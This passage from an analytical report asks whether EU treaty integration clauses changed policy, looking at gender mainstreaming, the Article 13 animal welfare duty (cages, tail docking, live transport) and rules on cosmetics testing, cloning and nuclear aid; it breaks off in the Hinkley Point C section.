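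Even in the funds with detailed rules, the effect of mainstreaming on gender equality is unknown. Officials met the requirement more often when preparing programmes than when carrying them out, and their annual reports described actions but not results. The EU's average score on its 100-point Gender Equality Index rose by only 5.4 points between 2005 and the 2019 edition, and nobody can tell how much of that was due to mainstreaming.

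The Commission adopted a stronger gender strategy in 2020, while the audit was under way. That November the EU institutions agreed that the Commission should develop a method for measuring spending on gender equality and test it on some programmes by January 2023. The auditors later compared five cross-cutting priorities, including climate, biodiversity and gender, in 11 programmes. According to The Brussels Times' *The Commission needs to improve budget reporting on cross-cutting policy priorities*, they still found major differences in how the Commission had built these priorities into the budget.

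### How a shared goal gets lost

Critics of mainstreaming argue that when every department shares a goal, no department has to answer for it. For 2016–2019, the Commission gave a group of officials from across its departments the job of steering gender mainstreaming. The group had no authority to do so, and few of its members were formally responsible for gender equality in their own department. It was supposed to consider writing a progress report in 2017, but no report appeared. Candel found the same problem with environmental strategies. Often only the environment ministry seriously tried to implement them.

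A government can make someone responsible for promoting gender equality or environmental aims, but that person still depends on colleagues in other departments. The European Commission's development aid department had its own gender unit, a commissioner whose mandate covered gender equality, and a performance indicator for the share of its projects that promoted it. Finland tried to share responsibility by building environmental aims into its technology policy and innovation aims into its environmental policy. This worked fairly well in the strategies but less well in the funding programmes. Clear responsibility seems necessary, since projects often stall without it.

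Vague goals tend to weaken between a strategy and the projects that carry it out. In one study that Runhaar and colleagues describe, businesses applying for regional development money ticked a box to declare that their project benefited environmental sustainability. Nobody had defined what that meant, so the applicants decided for themselves. Another researcher found that in British transport policy, each stage between the policy and its implementation weakened the environmental goals further, until it was unclear what they required.

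More precise duties can prevent some of this, as the gender rules for the regional and social funds suggest. Candel draws a similar lesson from the successful nutrition programmes in his review, which had a clear target group, undernourished children. The drawback is that more precise duties are narrower, as with the EU's climate assessments.

Values also conflict, and economic aims often take priority. In the environmental review, conflicting interests were a barrier in 40 of the 74 cases with no recorded measures on the ground. Under its food policy from the 1970s onwards, Norway's government used price subsidies both to improve the national diet and to support farm production, and production came to dominate. Mainstreaming moved the conflict into the subsidy rules, where farming interests were stronger.

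Supporters answer that officials can often present the value as helping the department's own work. *Tools for integrating environmental objectives into policy and practice* (Runhaar, 2016) gives the example of climate adaptation, which planners may resist as an extra cost but accept as a way to keep a city safe and attractive. In the environmental review, linking the value to the department's own goals helped in 10 of the 21 cases that were put into practice. This is good practical advice, but it works best where the value and the department's interests already coincide. Where they do not, as with a cheaper road through a nature reserve, a duty to consider leaves the choice to the department that wants the road.

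Another criticism is that officials learn to treat mainstreaming as a formality. The Commission described the gender balance among participants in Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, as "excellent" without giving figures, although its own data showed about two and a half times as many men as women in information technology. The climate percentages can also encourage this, because a department can raise its percentage by reclassifying what it already does.

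But procedures also did better than any other tool in the environmental review. Whether they work may depend on whether someone can enforce them. Candel finds one comparison particularly convincing, between the Commission's successive programmes to recruit, keep and fairly treat women officials. The early programmes relied on encouragement and brought small gains, while the fourth used firmer instruments, and most departments then improved measurably. An employer has direct control over its staff, so this result may not carry over fully to policy. Runhaar reports a review of 165 evaluations of low-carbon policies, in which policies aimed at planning or behaviour achieved positive results more often than policies aimed at performance. That is encouraging for duties that work through planning, though most of the policies concerned firms, not governments.

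The last worry is that mainstreaming weakens the department that used to defend the value, though the evidence for this is thin. If everyone is responsible for the environment, a finance minister may ask why the environment ministry needs so many staff. The Commission did replace its formal gender strategy with a non-binding staff document for 2016–2019, a change that an evaluation for the Commission called a "political downgrade". But at about the same time, it also dropped gender mainstreaming from the responsible commissioner's objectives. A general loss of interest explains both changes better than the idea that mainstreaming had displaced the older approach.

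Runhaar and colleagues argue that a government needs both a specialised department and mainstreaming. Britain has an expert climate committee, but it could not cut emissions without changes in energy, farming and urban policy. Some German local administrations used climate funding to hire adaptation officers to bring climate risks into other departments' plans. Because these specialists did the mainstreaming, cutting their posts would end both the expertise and the mainstreaming.

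### The missing comparison

Researchers can hardly tell what officials would have decided without the EU clauses, because the clauses apply across the EU at the same time, leaving no member states without the duty for comparison. Comparing the years before and after is not much better, since public opinion, energy prices and other laws changed too. Researchers who studied how Austria had built climate aims into its housing policy found that emissions had fallen, but they did not attribute the fall to the strategy, because officials had hardly implemented it.

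Failures are just as hard to interpret. Candel reports a study that found no significant improvement in the British environment after 15 years of official efforts at integration, but without those efforts the environment might have been much the same or considerably worse. The long lists of barriers are hard to interpret too. In the adaptation review, Runhaar and colleagues found that coordination between departments appeared 17 times as a help and 18 times as an obstacle. Researchers who mostly study failures cannot tell whether the factors they find are also present in successes.

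The review of nutrition and child development programmes that Candel praises drew on four studies with better designs, each of which included a comparison. In Cali, Colombia, researchers randomly assigned undernourished children to a combined programme in childcare centres, and the good results led Colombia to set up a national programme. A study in Mozambique randomly assigned whole communities. Studies of national programmes in Colombia and Bolivia compared children who had taken part for different lengths of time. Most of the four studies found benefits for children's development.

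Some of the most favourable results in the review thus came from the studies with the strongest methods, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that integration always fails. But the programmes delivered food and early education to children directly. A duty on ministries to consider a value works through many more steps, and the Colombian results are poor evidence about those steps. A more direct test would be to introduce an assessment requirement in some regions or departments before others, ideally in random order, and then compare their decisions.

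Defenders of mainstreaming also argue that its effects are slow. This is a fair point about outcomes, since emissions depend on power stations and buildings that last for decades, and climate adaptation was a new policy field when researchers began to study it. It is a weaker excuse for missing outputs, because officials can add a gender analysis to an impact assessment within months. The gender clause had been in force for almost two decades when the Scrutiny Board found that hardly any assessments mentioned gender equality.

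### How much of this is about the treaty clauses?

Much of the evidence does not concern the treaty clauses. The adaptation review contains no cases at EU level. Candel left out legal principles that were not part of a strategy, so the ten failures he reports are failures of strategies. The studies do not show what a clause achieves on its own. In the environmental review, Runhaar and colleagues grouped treaty clauses with other constitutional and legal provisions.

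The clearest finding within the EU is that a treaty clause is not enough by itself. Runhaar and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Commission departments kept to their own objectives despite their legal duty to integrate environmental concerns, and the gender audit found some departments doing the same sixteen years later. A treaty clause is not necessary either. Norway, which is outside the EU, appears in the environmental review as often as Sweden, with 11 cases each. Sweden's bioenergy policy, one of the two successes in Candel's review, was expanding before the country joined the EU, so the clause cannot have started it.

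The clauses may still have an indirect effect by leading lawmakers to write the more detailed rules that do change what officials produce. The gender requirement in the regional and social funds could be an example, but the EU had also committed to gender mainstreaming at the United Nations in 1995 and might have written the same rule without Article 8. Article 8 was still in force when the Commission drafted the regulation for the 2021–2027 budget, but the first draft left out the detailed requirement. A later version restored it.

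## Has Article 13 improved the treatment of animals?

The EU adopted nearly all its welfare laws for farm animals before Article 13 entered the treaty in December 2009, and it has added very little since. Hens and sows are better off than in 2009, but mainly because of bans that lawmakers passed years earlier. Campaigners have repeatedly accused the Commission of breaching the article and have seldom changed its mind. They won a court case against it in November 2026, but they relied on a different law.

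### Farm-animal law before and after 2009

The first European directive on animal welfare, in 1974, required slaughterhouses to stun animals. The table lists the main laws adopted since 1991.

| Adopted | Law | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Directives on calves and on pigs | First minimum standards for both species; a 1997 amendment phased out narrow crates for calves |
| 1998 | Directive on all farmed animals | General rules on housing, feeding and care |
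| July 1999 | Directive on laying hens | Ended barren battery cages from 2012 |
| 2001 | Amendment to the pigs directive | Ended individual stalls for sows during most of pregnancy from 2013 |
| December 2004 | Transport regulation (published in 2005) | Rules on journey times, vehicles and permits |
| 2007 | Directive on chickens kept for meat | Limits on crowding |
| September 2009 | Slaughter regulation | Stricter rules on stunning and handling |
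| December 2009 | Article 13 takes effect | |
| 2010 | Directive on laboratory animals | Tighter control of experiments |
| 2018 | Organic farming regulation | Welfare standards for producers who want the organic label |

Neither of the last two laws sets standards for ordinary farms. A defender of Article 13 would be only partly right to reply that the EU had already covered the main species by 2009 and so had less left to do, because dairy cows have no directive of their own. Compassion in World Farming, the campaign group that published *Animal Welfare Article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2014), had been asking the Commission for a law on dairy cows since 2011. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food and animal welfare, had concluded in 2009 that breeding for high milk yield was the major cause of poor welfare in these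 cows. The Commission declined the group's request, pointing to the 1998 directive and a European recommendation on cattle.

Farmed fish did no better in the fisheries policy that the Commission proposed in 2011. The preamble stated that the policy should pay full regard to animal welfare "where relevant", but the operative articles contained nothing on the welfare of farmed fish, and the Commission refused to support adding any such provisions.

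The dispute over long journeys tested what Article 13 requires. In 2012 the campaign group Animals' Angels presented more than a million signatures for an eight-hour limit on transport to slaughter, and 395 members of the European Parliament, more than half, backed the same limit. The Commission had acknowledged in 2011 that "severe animal welfare problems during transport persist", but it preferred to enforce the existing rules better. Animals' Angels replied that Article 13 applies to "formulating and implementing" policy, so better enforcement could not replace properly considering stronger rules. According to Compassion in World Farming, the Commission merely repeated its decision. The campaigners had the better reading of the text, but the Commission could have complied with the article by considering the limit and giving reasons for rejecting it.

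Compassion in World Farming made a similar complaint about farm subsidies. It calculated that 0.1% of the €55 billion annual farm budget went to improving animal welfare, and cited German research that found welfare had worsened in 40% of the pig housing built with modernisation subsidies.

These refusals and the table suggest that a place in the treaty does not by itself bring more legislation. Article 13 may still have had an effect, since without it the EU might have weakened its existing laws. Comparing the periods before and after December 2009 is also a poor test, because the animal welfare protocol had imposed almost the same duty since May 1999, with the same legal rank as the treaty. The EU adopted five of the laws in the table during those ten years. Other changes also complicate the comparison. The EU grew from 15 to 27 members between 2004 and 2007, and the Lisbon Treaty gave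 the Parliament an equal say over farm law, where previously the Council only had to consult it.

Outcomes are an even less reliable guide to Article 13's effect. Hens and sows gained most just after the article came into force, when farmers had to give up barren cages in 2012 and sow stalls in 2013. But the Council had agreed to those bans in 1999 and 2001, so someone comparing the animals' housing in 2008 and 2014 might wrongly credit the article for the improvement.

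### Thirty years of illegal tail docking

Pigs in bare, crowded pens sometimes bite each other's tails, and the wounds can become infected. To prevent this, farmers cut off part of the tail in a piglet's first days, usually without an anaesthetic. The current pigs directive, from 2008, allows this only if there is evidence of injuries from biting and the farmer has first tried other measures, such as improving the pens or keeping fewer pigs in them. The directive also requires that pigs always have material such as straw to root in and chew, because pigs with something to do bite less.

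Both rules date from the 1990s, yet docking remained normal. In 2007 EFSA estimated that farmers docked more than 90% of the EU's pigs. In a survey of 24 European countries published in 2018, the veterinary researcher Nancy De Briyne and colleagues found an average of 77%. The two figures come from different methods, so they are weak evidence of a decline. Sweden and Finland have banned docking altogether, and their farmers raise pigs with whole tails, so commercial farming without docking is possible.

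The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reached a similar conclusion in *Animal welfare in the EU* (2018), which examined the gap between the EU's aims and what happened on farms, in lorries and in slaughterhouses. Its inspectors found signs of docking on a Romanian farm that was receiving EU money to improve animal welfare, as reported in FarmingUK's *Member States frequently flout EU animal welfare laws, auditors warn*. They also found unfit animals in transit, breaches of the rules on long journeys, and a French slaughterhouse that stunned calves at the back of the head instead of the approved position at the front.

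According to the news site European Interest, the auditors also credited governments with moving sows into groups and getting rid of barren cages. The contrast with docking suggests that rules work better when inspectors can easily check them. An inspector can easily see a barren cage, but to decide whether a farmer docks "routinely", the inspector has to judge whether the farmer tried enough alternatives first.

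The Commission enforced the two kinds of rule differently. It opened proceedings against 13 governments that missed the deadline for ending the use of barren cages, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Italy and Greece. It issued a non-binding recommendation on docking in 2016 and then asked governments for action plans, but by the time of the audit it had not taken any government to court over docking. It had practical reasons for caution, because nearly every government was in breach and a farmer who stops docking without changing the pens may end up with more bitten pigs.

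Nobody outside the Commission could force it to do more. National authorities inspect farms, and the Commission may take a government to court for neglecting inspections, but the Court of Justice has long held that no citizen or group can make it do so. Standing rules prevent most private parties from challenging the Commission's own acts. Compassion in World Farming explains why the remaining route, an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU, looked just as unpromising. A private party can complain only that an institution failed to address an act to that party, and the institution can end the matter by stating its position.

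National courts are sometimes more open to cases from animal welfare groups. British judges accepted Compassion in World Farming's standing in all three cases it had brought since 1990, though it won none of them. The group suspects that the Commission's immunity from such cases has made it careless about Article 13. Immunity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Commission pursued 13 governments over cages when nobody could have compelled it to. A clear rule and a fixed deadline seem to have mattered at least as much.

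### End the Cage Age

The best-known test of the EU's commitment to farm animals is a European citizens' initiative that Compassion in World Farming launched in 2018. The Commission must answer such a petition if it gets at least a million signatures, with minimum numbers from at least seven member states. This one asked for a ban on cages for hens, sows, calves, rabbits, ducks, geese, quail and breeding chickens. The European Commission's *End the Cage Age* records that the organisers submitted 1,397,113 signatures in October 2020. The Parliament supported the initiative in a resolution the following June.

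On 30 June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023 that would phase out and finally prohibit cages for all of these animals. In preparation, it finished a review of the existing legislation in September 2022, and EFSA published opinions on every species in the initiative, but the Commission never proposed the law.

In November 2023 the citizens' committee, the small group formally behind the initiative, asked the Commission to confirm its plans and set a new date. The Commission answered on 5 February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed more preparation and more consultation with farmers. It gave no date and refused to let the committee see its file, which the committee wanted after reports of lobbying by the farm industry (Apelblat, 2026, *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*). The European Ombudsman had already opened an inquiry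 into complaints about the delay when the committee went to court.

The committee sued in March 2024 on two grounds, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 March 2024* (2024). It argued that the 2019 regulation on citizens' initiatives and the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter required the Commission to set a timeline, and that Article 41 also entitled the committee to access the file. It did not rely on Article 13. The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reported that, at the hearing in March 2026, the Commission argued that its timeline had been "indicative and not binding" and did not claim to need more research.

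The General Court ruled for the committee on the main point on 25 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-151/24* (2026), the judges held that the Commission must set out a timeline for the measures it intends to take and replace that timeline once it expires. Citizens and the Parliament need the dates to follow the Commission's work and take part in the debate. The judges refused access to the file because the right of access does not cover the preparation of general measures such as a legislative proposal. Either side can appeal on points of law until early February 2027.

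Compassion in World Farming's 2014 analysis helps explain the victory. Article 265 had seemed useless to animal groups because EU law did not oblige the Commission to address anything to them, and any reply would defeat a claim. The citizens' initiative regulation, however, specifically required the Commission to publish a timeline, so a letter confirming good intentions was not enough. Article 13 requires no document and sets no date, so the committee probably could not have won the same ruling with it.

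The victory is also narrow. The obligation lasts only as long as the Commission still intends to act, so the Commission could escape it by openly dropping the plan. Gabriela Kubíková commented in the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that "The Court does not order the Commission to ban cages". The institute also fears a chilling effect, in which the Commission answers future initiatives without giving dates it could be held to. That risk is real, but a vague answer to a million signatures would also hurt the Commission politically.

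### Hens, pigs, lorries and pets at the end of 2026

The Commission had set new dates before the judgment. It consulted the public on farm-animal rules from September 2025, and in its livestock strategy of July 2026 it promised a proposal on laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and one on pigs by the second quarter of 2027. The Danish article *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (Økologisk Nu, 2026) pointed out that the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits. It also omits calves, geese and quail, although the 2021 promise covered all of these animals.

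A draft of the first proposal leaked in November, and FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reported the draft's main terms. New and refurbished egg farms would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing ones would have 12 years. If the law took effect in 2028, the last cages would be removed in 2040, nearly two decades after the promise. Hatcheries would have to stop the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, within five years, or ten if they export chicks.

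The draft estimated that production would cost about 0.3 cents more per egg and that shop prices would rise by about 0.53%. Such small increases make it hard to justify the long wait as a way to protect consumers, but farmers have to pay for new buildings up front. The Commission had tentatively scheduled the presentation for 9 December 2026, and its departments were still consulting each other on the text in mid-November.

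In 2025 about 135.2 million EU hens, 34.5% of the flock, still lived in "enriched" cages, which the 1999 directive allows because they have a nest, a perch and a little more space. The proposal on pigs looks less certain than the one on hens. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy noticed that the Commission's work programme for 2027, published on 4 November, did not mention the pigs proposal. The programme did not mention hens either, but the Commission planned to propose those rules before 2027.

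In December 2023, when the cage proposal was due, the Commission instead proposed a new transport regulation and the first EU law on the welfare of dogs and cats. The transport proposal would limit journeys to slaughter to nine hours. Animals' Angels had asked for an eight-hour limit eleven years earlier. In May 2026, the Commission still listed transport among the rules it was working to modernise.

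The dogs and cats regulation got further. It sets standards for breeders, sellers and shelters and makes animals traceable. The Parliament and the Council finalised it in 2025 after almost two years of negotiation, and the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *Recent Developments in EU Animal Law* forecast its formal adoption in 2026. Article 13 binds lawmakers here too, because selling pets across borders concerns the internal market. But the article applied just as much to pigs, so the law probably owes its progress more to the popularity of dogs and cats and the weakness of the industry opposing it.

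The EU has acted faster on mink through environmental law. In July 2025 the Commission added the American mink to the EU's list of invasive species, which will prohibit keeping or breeding the animals from August 2027. Governments can apply for exemptions, and Denmark has said it will. About 1.5 million people had signed a citizens' initiative against fur farming, but the legal reason for the mink ban is the harm that escaped animals do to nature. Poland has gone further with a national law that requires every fur farm to close by the end of 2033.

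### A charge of window-dressing

On 17 April 2026, 33 members of the European Parliament warned in a letter to Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi that Article 13 was close to becoming window-dressing. About half were Greens, and three belonged to the centre-right European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. The members gave three examples where they argued the Commission had not taken the article seriously or had not explained why other concerns came first.

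The first concerned the gas that slaughterhouses use to stun pigs. High concentrations of carbon dioxide cause pain, fear and breathlessness before a pig loses consciousness, and EFSA had concluded that this is unavoidable because it is inherent in the method. The research consortium PigStun had identified humane alternatives, but the Commission decided not to propose removing the gas from the list of permitted methods.

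The members then complained that the Commission had failed to enforce the rules on docking and on straw or similar material. Their last example was its refusal to end or reduce live animal exports to the Middle East and North Africa, where they say slaughterhouses breach international welfare standards. They put this trade at about three million cattle and sheep a year. Compassion in World Farming's figure in 2014 was about 1.8 million, including exports to Turkey. Both numbers come from critics of the trade, who may have counted differently, but there is no sign in them that Article 13 reduced it.

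The gas example is the most damaging because the scientific advice was unusually clear and alternatives existed. A decision-maker who had paid full regard to pigs should at least have been able to explain the refusal. A good explanation may exist, since new equipment is expensive and a method that works in trials may not suit a large slaughterhouse, but the members' point was that the Commission ought to publish it. The other examples are less damaging because docking is an enforcement failure that began long before the article, and an export ban might just send buyers to other countries.

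They accepted that the article does not always put animals first, and asked for a procedure for the Commission and the other institutions to follow when preparing and carrying out policy in the fields Article 13 lists. The institutions would first take account of the opinions of EFSA and other expert bodies, such as the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe. They would then consider other effects, including those that strengthen the case for animals, such as the lower use of antibiotics that often comes with better welfare, and those that weaken it, such as cost. Finally, they would publish a detailed report naming the evidence and justifying any decision to give animals less weight than the science and ethics suggested.

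Compassion in World Farming had asked for nearly the same report in 2014, but its version was stronger because it expressly covered decisions not to act, which campaigners usually want to challenge. The group also proposed changing the treaty so that civil society groups could sue, with voluntary review by an independent body until then. The members left out any means of enforcement. Britain, no longer bound by Article 13 after leaving the EU, has set up an Animal Sentience Committee that reports on whether ministers have considered animals.

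A published report could still help without a court. A missing one would be as easy to spot as the gaps the Ombudsman found in the Commission's climate records. Officials might fill the reports with stock phrases, but that would be a harder way to satisfy a duty to explain each departure from EFSA's advice than a duty to mention animals. The Parliament as a whole, unlike the 33 members, can also sue another institution for failing to act, as it did in the 1980s when the Council neglected transport policy.

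### The Commission's reply, and a mixed verdict

The European Commission presents a much more favourable record. On its animal welfare page, updated in May 2026, it says 360 million laying hens and 12 million sows have better lives because of EU legislation. It also lists limits on cages for veal calves, the ban on cosmetics testing, training for more than 2,000 vets since 2006, and its answers to two citizens' initiatives. In 2024 it put a commissioner formally in charge of animal welfare for the first time.

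These are real gains, but nearly all the large ones come from the laws in the first part of the table, which predate December 2009, or from others of the same period. About a third of the hens that benefited still live in enriched cages. Among the newer items, the Commission's answers to initiatives are outputs at best, and it broke the main promise in one of them. Appointing a commissioner may matter more in the long run, since shared goals tend to fail when nobody is responsible for them.

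In *Taking Stock of Art. 13 TFEU in EU Agriculture*, the legal scholar Ryland (2023) finds that Article 13 "is not driving" farm-animal policy or the revision of the legislation, and she considers its legal force still in doubt. But she thinks the Court's rulings on slaughter, especially the one on Flanders, strengthened the article's constitutional standing and recognised growing public concern for farm animals. She argues that the Court could take the article further.

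The first half of her assessment has held up since 2023. The cage proposal moved forward because of a petition, a promise with a deadline and a regulation that made the Commission accountable for it. Her hopes for the Court are reasonable where lawmakers have already written a rule for judges to interpret. But dairy cows still have no directive of their own, so even a judge who interpreted the law generously would have little to apply to them beyond the general standards of 1998.

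## Did the treaty clauses shape EU rules on new technologies?

The treaty clauses seem to have had very little influence on EU decisions about cosmetics testing, animal cloning, nuclear power or genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The outcomes depended mostly on the wording of specific laws and on whether governments could agree to pass them. These technologies are a fairer test of the clauses than the EU's main farm-animal laws, which Article 13 came too late to shape. Lawmakers wrote or rewrote many of the rules on them while the clauses, or their forerunners, were in force. The environmental clause had its clearest legal effect on nuclear power, by helping to bring the sector under EU environmental law, but it did not stop the disputed power station.

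### Cosmetics: a ban with dates

The EU has banned animal testing of finished cosmetics since September 2004 and of their ingredients since March 2009. It also banned the sale of animal-tested cosmetics from March 2009, but exempted three kinds of test until March 2013 because they were the hardest to replace: tests for harm from repeated doses, tests for harm to reproduction, and studies of how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance.

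The Parliament and the Council set all of these dates in a 2003 directive, six years before Article 13 took effect. The directive's preamble cited the animal welfare protocol, so the lawmakers at least had the duty in mind. But a directive had already promised a sales ban from 1998 back in 1993, when the only treaty text on animals was the non-binding Maastricht declaration. The Commission postponed that ban in 1997 and again in June 2000, a year after the protocol began obliging it to pay full regard to animal welfare.

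The 2003 directive worked better because the Commission could no longer change the dates on its own. France, which has a large cosmetics industry, asked the Court of Justice to annul the bans, but the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in 2005.

The best case for Article 13's influence is the Commission's decision in 2013 to let the sales ban take effect. The directive required the Commission to report back and make a proposal if alternatives would not be ready in time, and for the hardest tests they were not. The Commission chose to let the ban proceed anyway, which favoured animals, and Article 13 may have strengthened the case for that choice. However, the ban would take effect unless lawmakers changed the directive, and Parliament, which had fought for the ban, would have had to agree to any delay.

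When a member of the European Parliament asked about the scope of Article 13, Health Commissioner Tonio Borg, replying for the Commission, pointed to the cosmetics ban among recent efforts to improve animal welfare (Borg, 2013, *Answer given by Mr Borg on behalf of the Commission*). As with the cages for hens and sows, lawmakers had made the decision before Article 13, though the benefit arrived after it.

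### Tests done abroad

The sales ban covers ingredients that a company has tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements" of EU cosmetics law. Three members of the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU to sell products in Japan and China. The association asked the High Court in London whether the companies could still sell those products in Britain, and the High Court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

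In *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016), the Court held that a company may not sell a cosmetic in the EU if it relies on an animal test result in the product safety report, the document that shows the cosmetic is safe for its users there. This rule applies wherever the company carries out the test. The sales ban does not apply if the company merely keeps the result in the product's information file.

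The ruling was a sensible compromise. A ban limited to tests done in the EU would have encouraged companies to move their laboratories abroad, while a ban on any ingredient ever tested on animals for a foreign regulator would have closed the EU market to many products. But the ruling made the ban depend on how test results are used rather than on whether animals suffered. A company can still test an ingredient on rats for the Chinese market and sell the product in the EU if it proves the product's safety by other means.

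### Symrise: one ingredient under two laws

The German company Symrise imports homosalate, an ultraviolet filter used only in cosmetics such as sunscreen. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires importers and manufacturers to supply safety data on their substances. In March 2018 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) told Symrise to provide three more animal studies. One would test for harm from repeated doses in rats or rabbits, and the others for harm to unborn young and to reproduction in rats.

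The cosmetics ban had covered most of these kinds of test since 2013. Symrise argued that the ban should prevail because REACH applies "without prejudice" to the cosmetics rules on animal testing. It added that an EU scientific committee had already assessed homosalate for consumers, who rub it into their skin, and that factory workers wear protective equipment. The animal protection groups Cruelty Free Europe and PETA supported the company.

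The General Court of the European Union dismissed Symrise's action on 22 November 2023 (*Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The judges borrowed the test from the 2016 ruling. They reasoned that if the sales ban covers only tests that a company uses in the product safety report, so does the testing ban, which contains the same phrase. ECHA wanted the studies for another purpose, to protect the workers who make cosmetics. A substance that is safe on a bather's skin may not be safe for someone who inhales or swallows small amounts at work every day. REACH would have exempted Symrise if the company had shown that exposure was negligible throughout the substance's life cycle, but it had not applied for that exemption.

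The wording supports the Court's reading, and workers' health is a serious interest. Under that reading, however, companies can comply with the testing ban and still test the same ingredient on animals for a different file. PETA complained that the maker of such a product could even claim that nobody had tested it on animals. The judges did not consider this complaint because PETA had not raised it before ECHA's appeal board.

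Symrise also asked to run the studies one after another, because the first results might make the rest unnecessary. It estimated that the first study would use 100 animals and the other two about 3,200. REACH allows animal tests "only as a last resort", a much more exact instruction than Article 13's "full regard". ECHA replied that none of the studies could replace another, and the judges found no manifest error in that view.

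The judgment never mentions Article 13, although the article covers the internal market and REACH is an internal market law. Article 13 might have helped Symrise, because "without prejudice" is vague enough for a judge to prefer the reading that spares more animals, as the Court of Justice did for organic meat. It probably would not have outweighed workers' health. The case concerned thousands of animals, but neither the company, the two animal groups nor the judges appear to have treated the treaty's duty to animals as relevant.

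A parallel judgment on the same day reached the same result for a second sunscreen ingredient. Companies still cannot use new animal tests to prove a cosmetic safe for consumers, and the agency must accept alternatives where they exist. But the ban now gives little protection for an ingredient whose makers cannot show negligible exposure in the factory. Cruelty Free Europe called the ban "virtually meaningless", according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023), though that overstates the loss.

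### A plan to phase out the tests

CosmeticOBS, a trade publication, reported that the Commission had postponed a review of how the two laws fit together until the Symrise judgments. In 2023 the Commission also promised a wider plan in reply to a citizens' initiative, "Save Cruelty-Free Cosmetics". It published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* in June 2026. In it, the Commission reports more than 15 million uses of animals in tests that EU regulators required between 2015 and 2023, nearly 40% of them for chemical safety, and admits that progress has been too slow.

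The roadmap covers 15 areas of law, including industrial chemicals, pesticides and food additives. Regulators could act on some recommendations quickly, by adopting existing methods or dropping redundant tests. Others need more validation first. For the tests that are hardest to replace, including those for repeated doses and reproduction, the Commission thinks regulators will need a new way of judging safety. They would have to predict illness from changes in cells and molecules, often by combining several methods, rather than observe whether an animal falls ill.

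The second sentence of the Commission's plan recognises animals "as sentient beings", the phrase from Article 13, so the clause at least influenced the wording. But the Commission also argues that the new methods are cheaper and faster and that the market for laboratory alternatives could reach €30 billion by 2032. It might have written much the same plan for industrial reasons alone, and a citizens' initiative had already forced it to respond.

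The roadmap's stated objective is to replace animal tests gradually, with no final date, and only with methods that protect people and the environment equally well. That condition is reasonable for a sunscreen that children will wear, but it means animals benefit only after someone has proved that an alternative works. The 2003 directive instead set a date and left the industry to find the alternatives. According to Politis' *EU Sets Out Roadmap to End Animal Testing in Chemical Safety Assessments*, the Commission will hold a conference in 2029 to assess progress.

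### Cloning: clear evidence and no law

Cloning copies an adult animal by placing the nucleus of one of its cells in an egg and implanting the embryo in a surrogate mother. In 2008 the food safety authority EFSA found that a significant proportion of clones, mainly young calves and newborn piglets, suffered health problems that were often severe or fatal. Surrogate mothers also had abnormal pregnancies and difficult births. But EFSA found no sign that meat or milk from healthy clones was less safe than ordinary food. Article 13 covers both agriculture and the internal market, so the EU had to consider the findings on animal health.

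The first attempt to legislate failed in March 2011. The Parliament and the Council were revising the EU's rules on novel foods, meaning foods that Europeans had not eaten much before 1997, and could not agree on food from the descendants of clones. In December 2013 the Commission proposed two directives. One would have suspended both cloning for farming in the EU and the sale of live clones and cloned embryos. The other would have kept food from clones off the market. Cloning for research or to save rare breeds would have remained legal.

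The second proposal exposed a weakness of integration clauses, which provide no legal basis for legislation. Because food from clones appeared safe, the Commission based the food ban on Article 352 TFEU rather than the EU's ordinary powers. Article 352 is a reserve power for cases in which the treaties provide no other, and using it requires every government to agree. Article 13 required lawmakers to consider the welfare of clones, but it did not let them pass the ban without that agreement.

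In September 2015 the Parliament voted by 529 to 120 for a much stronger text. It would have covered all farmed animals, included the descendants of clones and food from them, and applied to imports. Members had a practical reason to include descendants. Clones are too expensive to use as food, so breeders use them as parents, and most of the food and profit comes from their descendants.

The Commission had left the clones' descendants out because they do not share the clones' health problems, and because tracing them would be costly and would provoke countries that export meat. Its position was defensible on welfare grounds alone, since a ban on the descendants' meat would help animals only indirectly, by making cloning abroad less profitable. Article 13 could not settle the disagreement, because both sides had considered animal welfare.

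The Council did not adopt either proposal. This is strong evidence that politics decided the outcome, since a ban on cloning itself should have had little economic effect. The Commission had reported in 2013 that nobody in the EU was cloning animals for farming. The restriction on imported food would have had a larger effect, and because the Parliament insisted on it, the cloning ban failed as well.

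Two specific laws partly fill the gap. The 1998 directive on farmed animals prohibits breeding procedures likely to cause suffering, which arguably covers cloning, though it leaves enforcement to national authorities. Since 2018 the revised novel foods regulation has also required sellers of food from clones to get permission first. But permission depends mainly on whether the food is safe for people, and almost not at all on the suffering that prompted the proposals. EFSA's findings on safety were favourable.

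### Hinkley Point C: the clause applies, and the aid stands

In October 2014 the Commission approved British support for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset. Britain needed approval because governments may not subsidise companies in ways that distort competition between member states unless the Commission agrees. Britain would guarantee the price of the electricity, compensate investors if a government closed the plant early for political reasons, and guarantee the project's bonds. Austria, a long-standing opponent of nuclear power, asked the EU courts to annul the approval, arguing among other things that the Commission had ignored the damage nuclear power could do to the environment.

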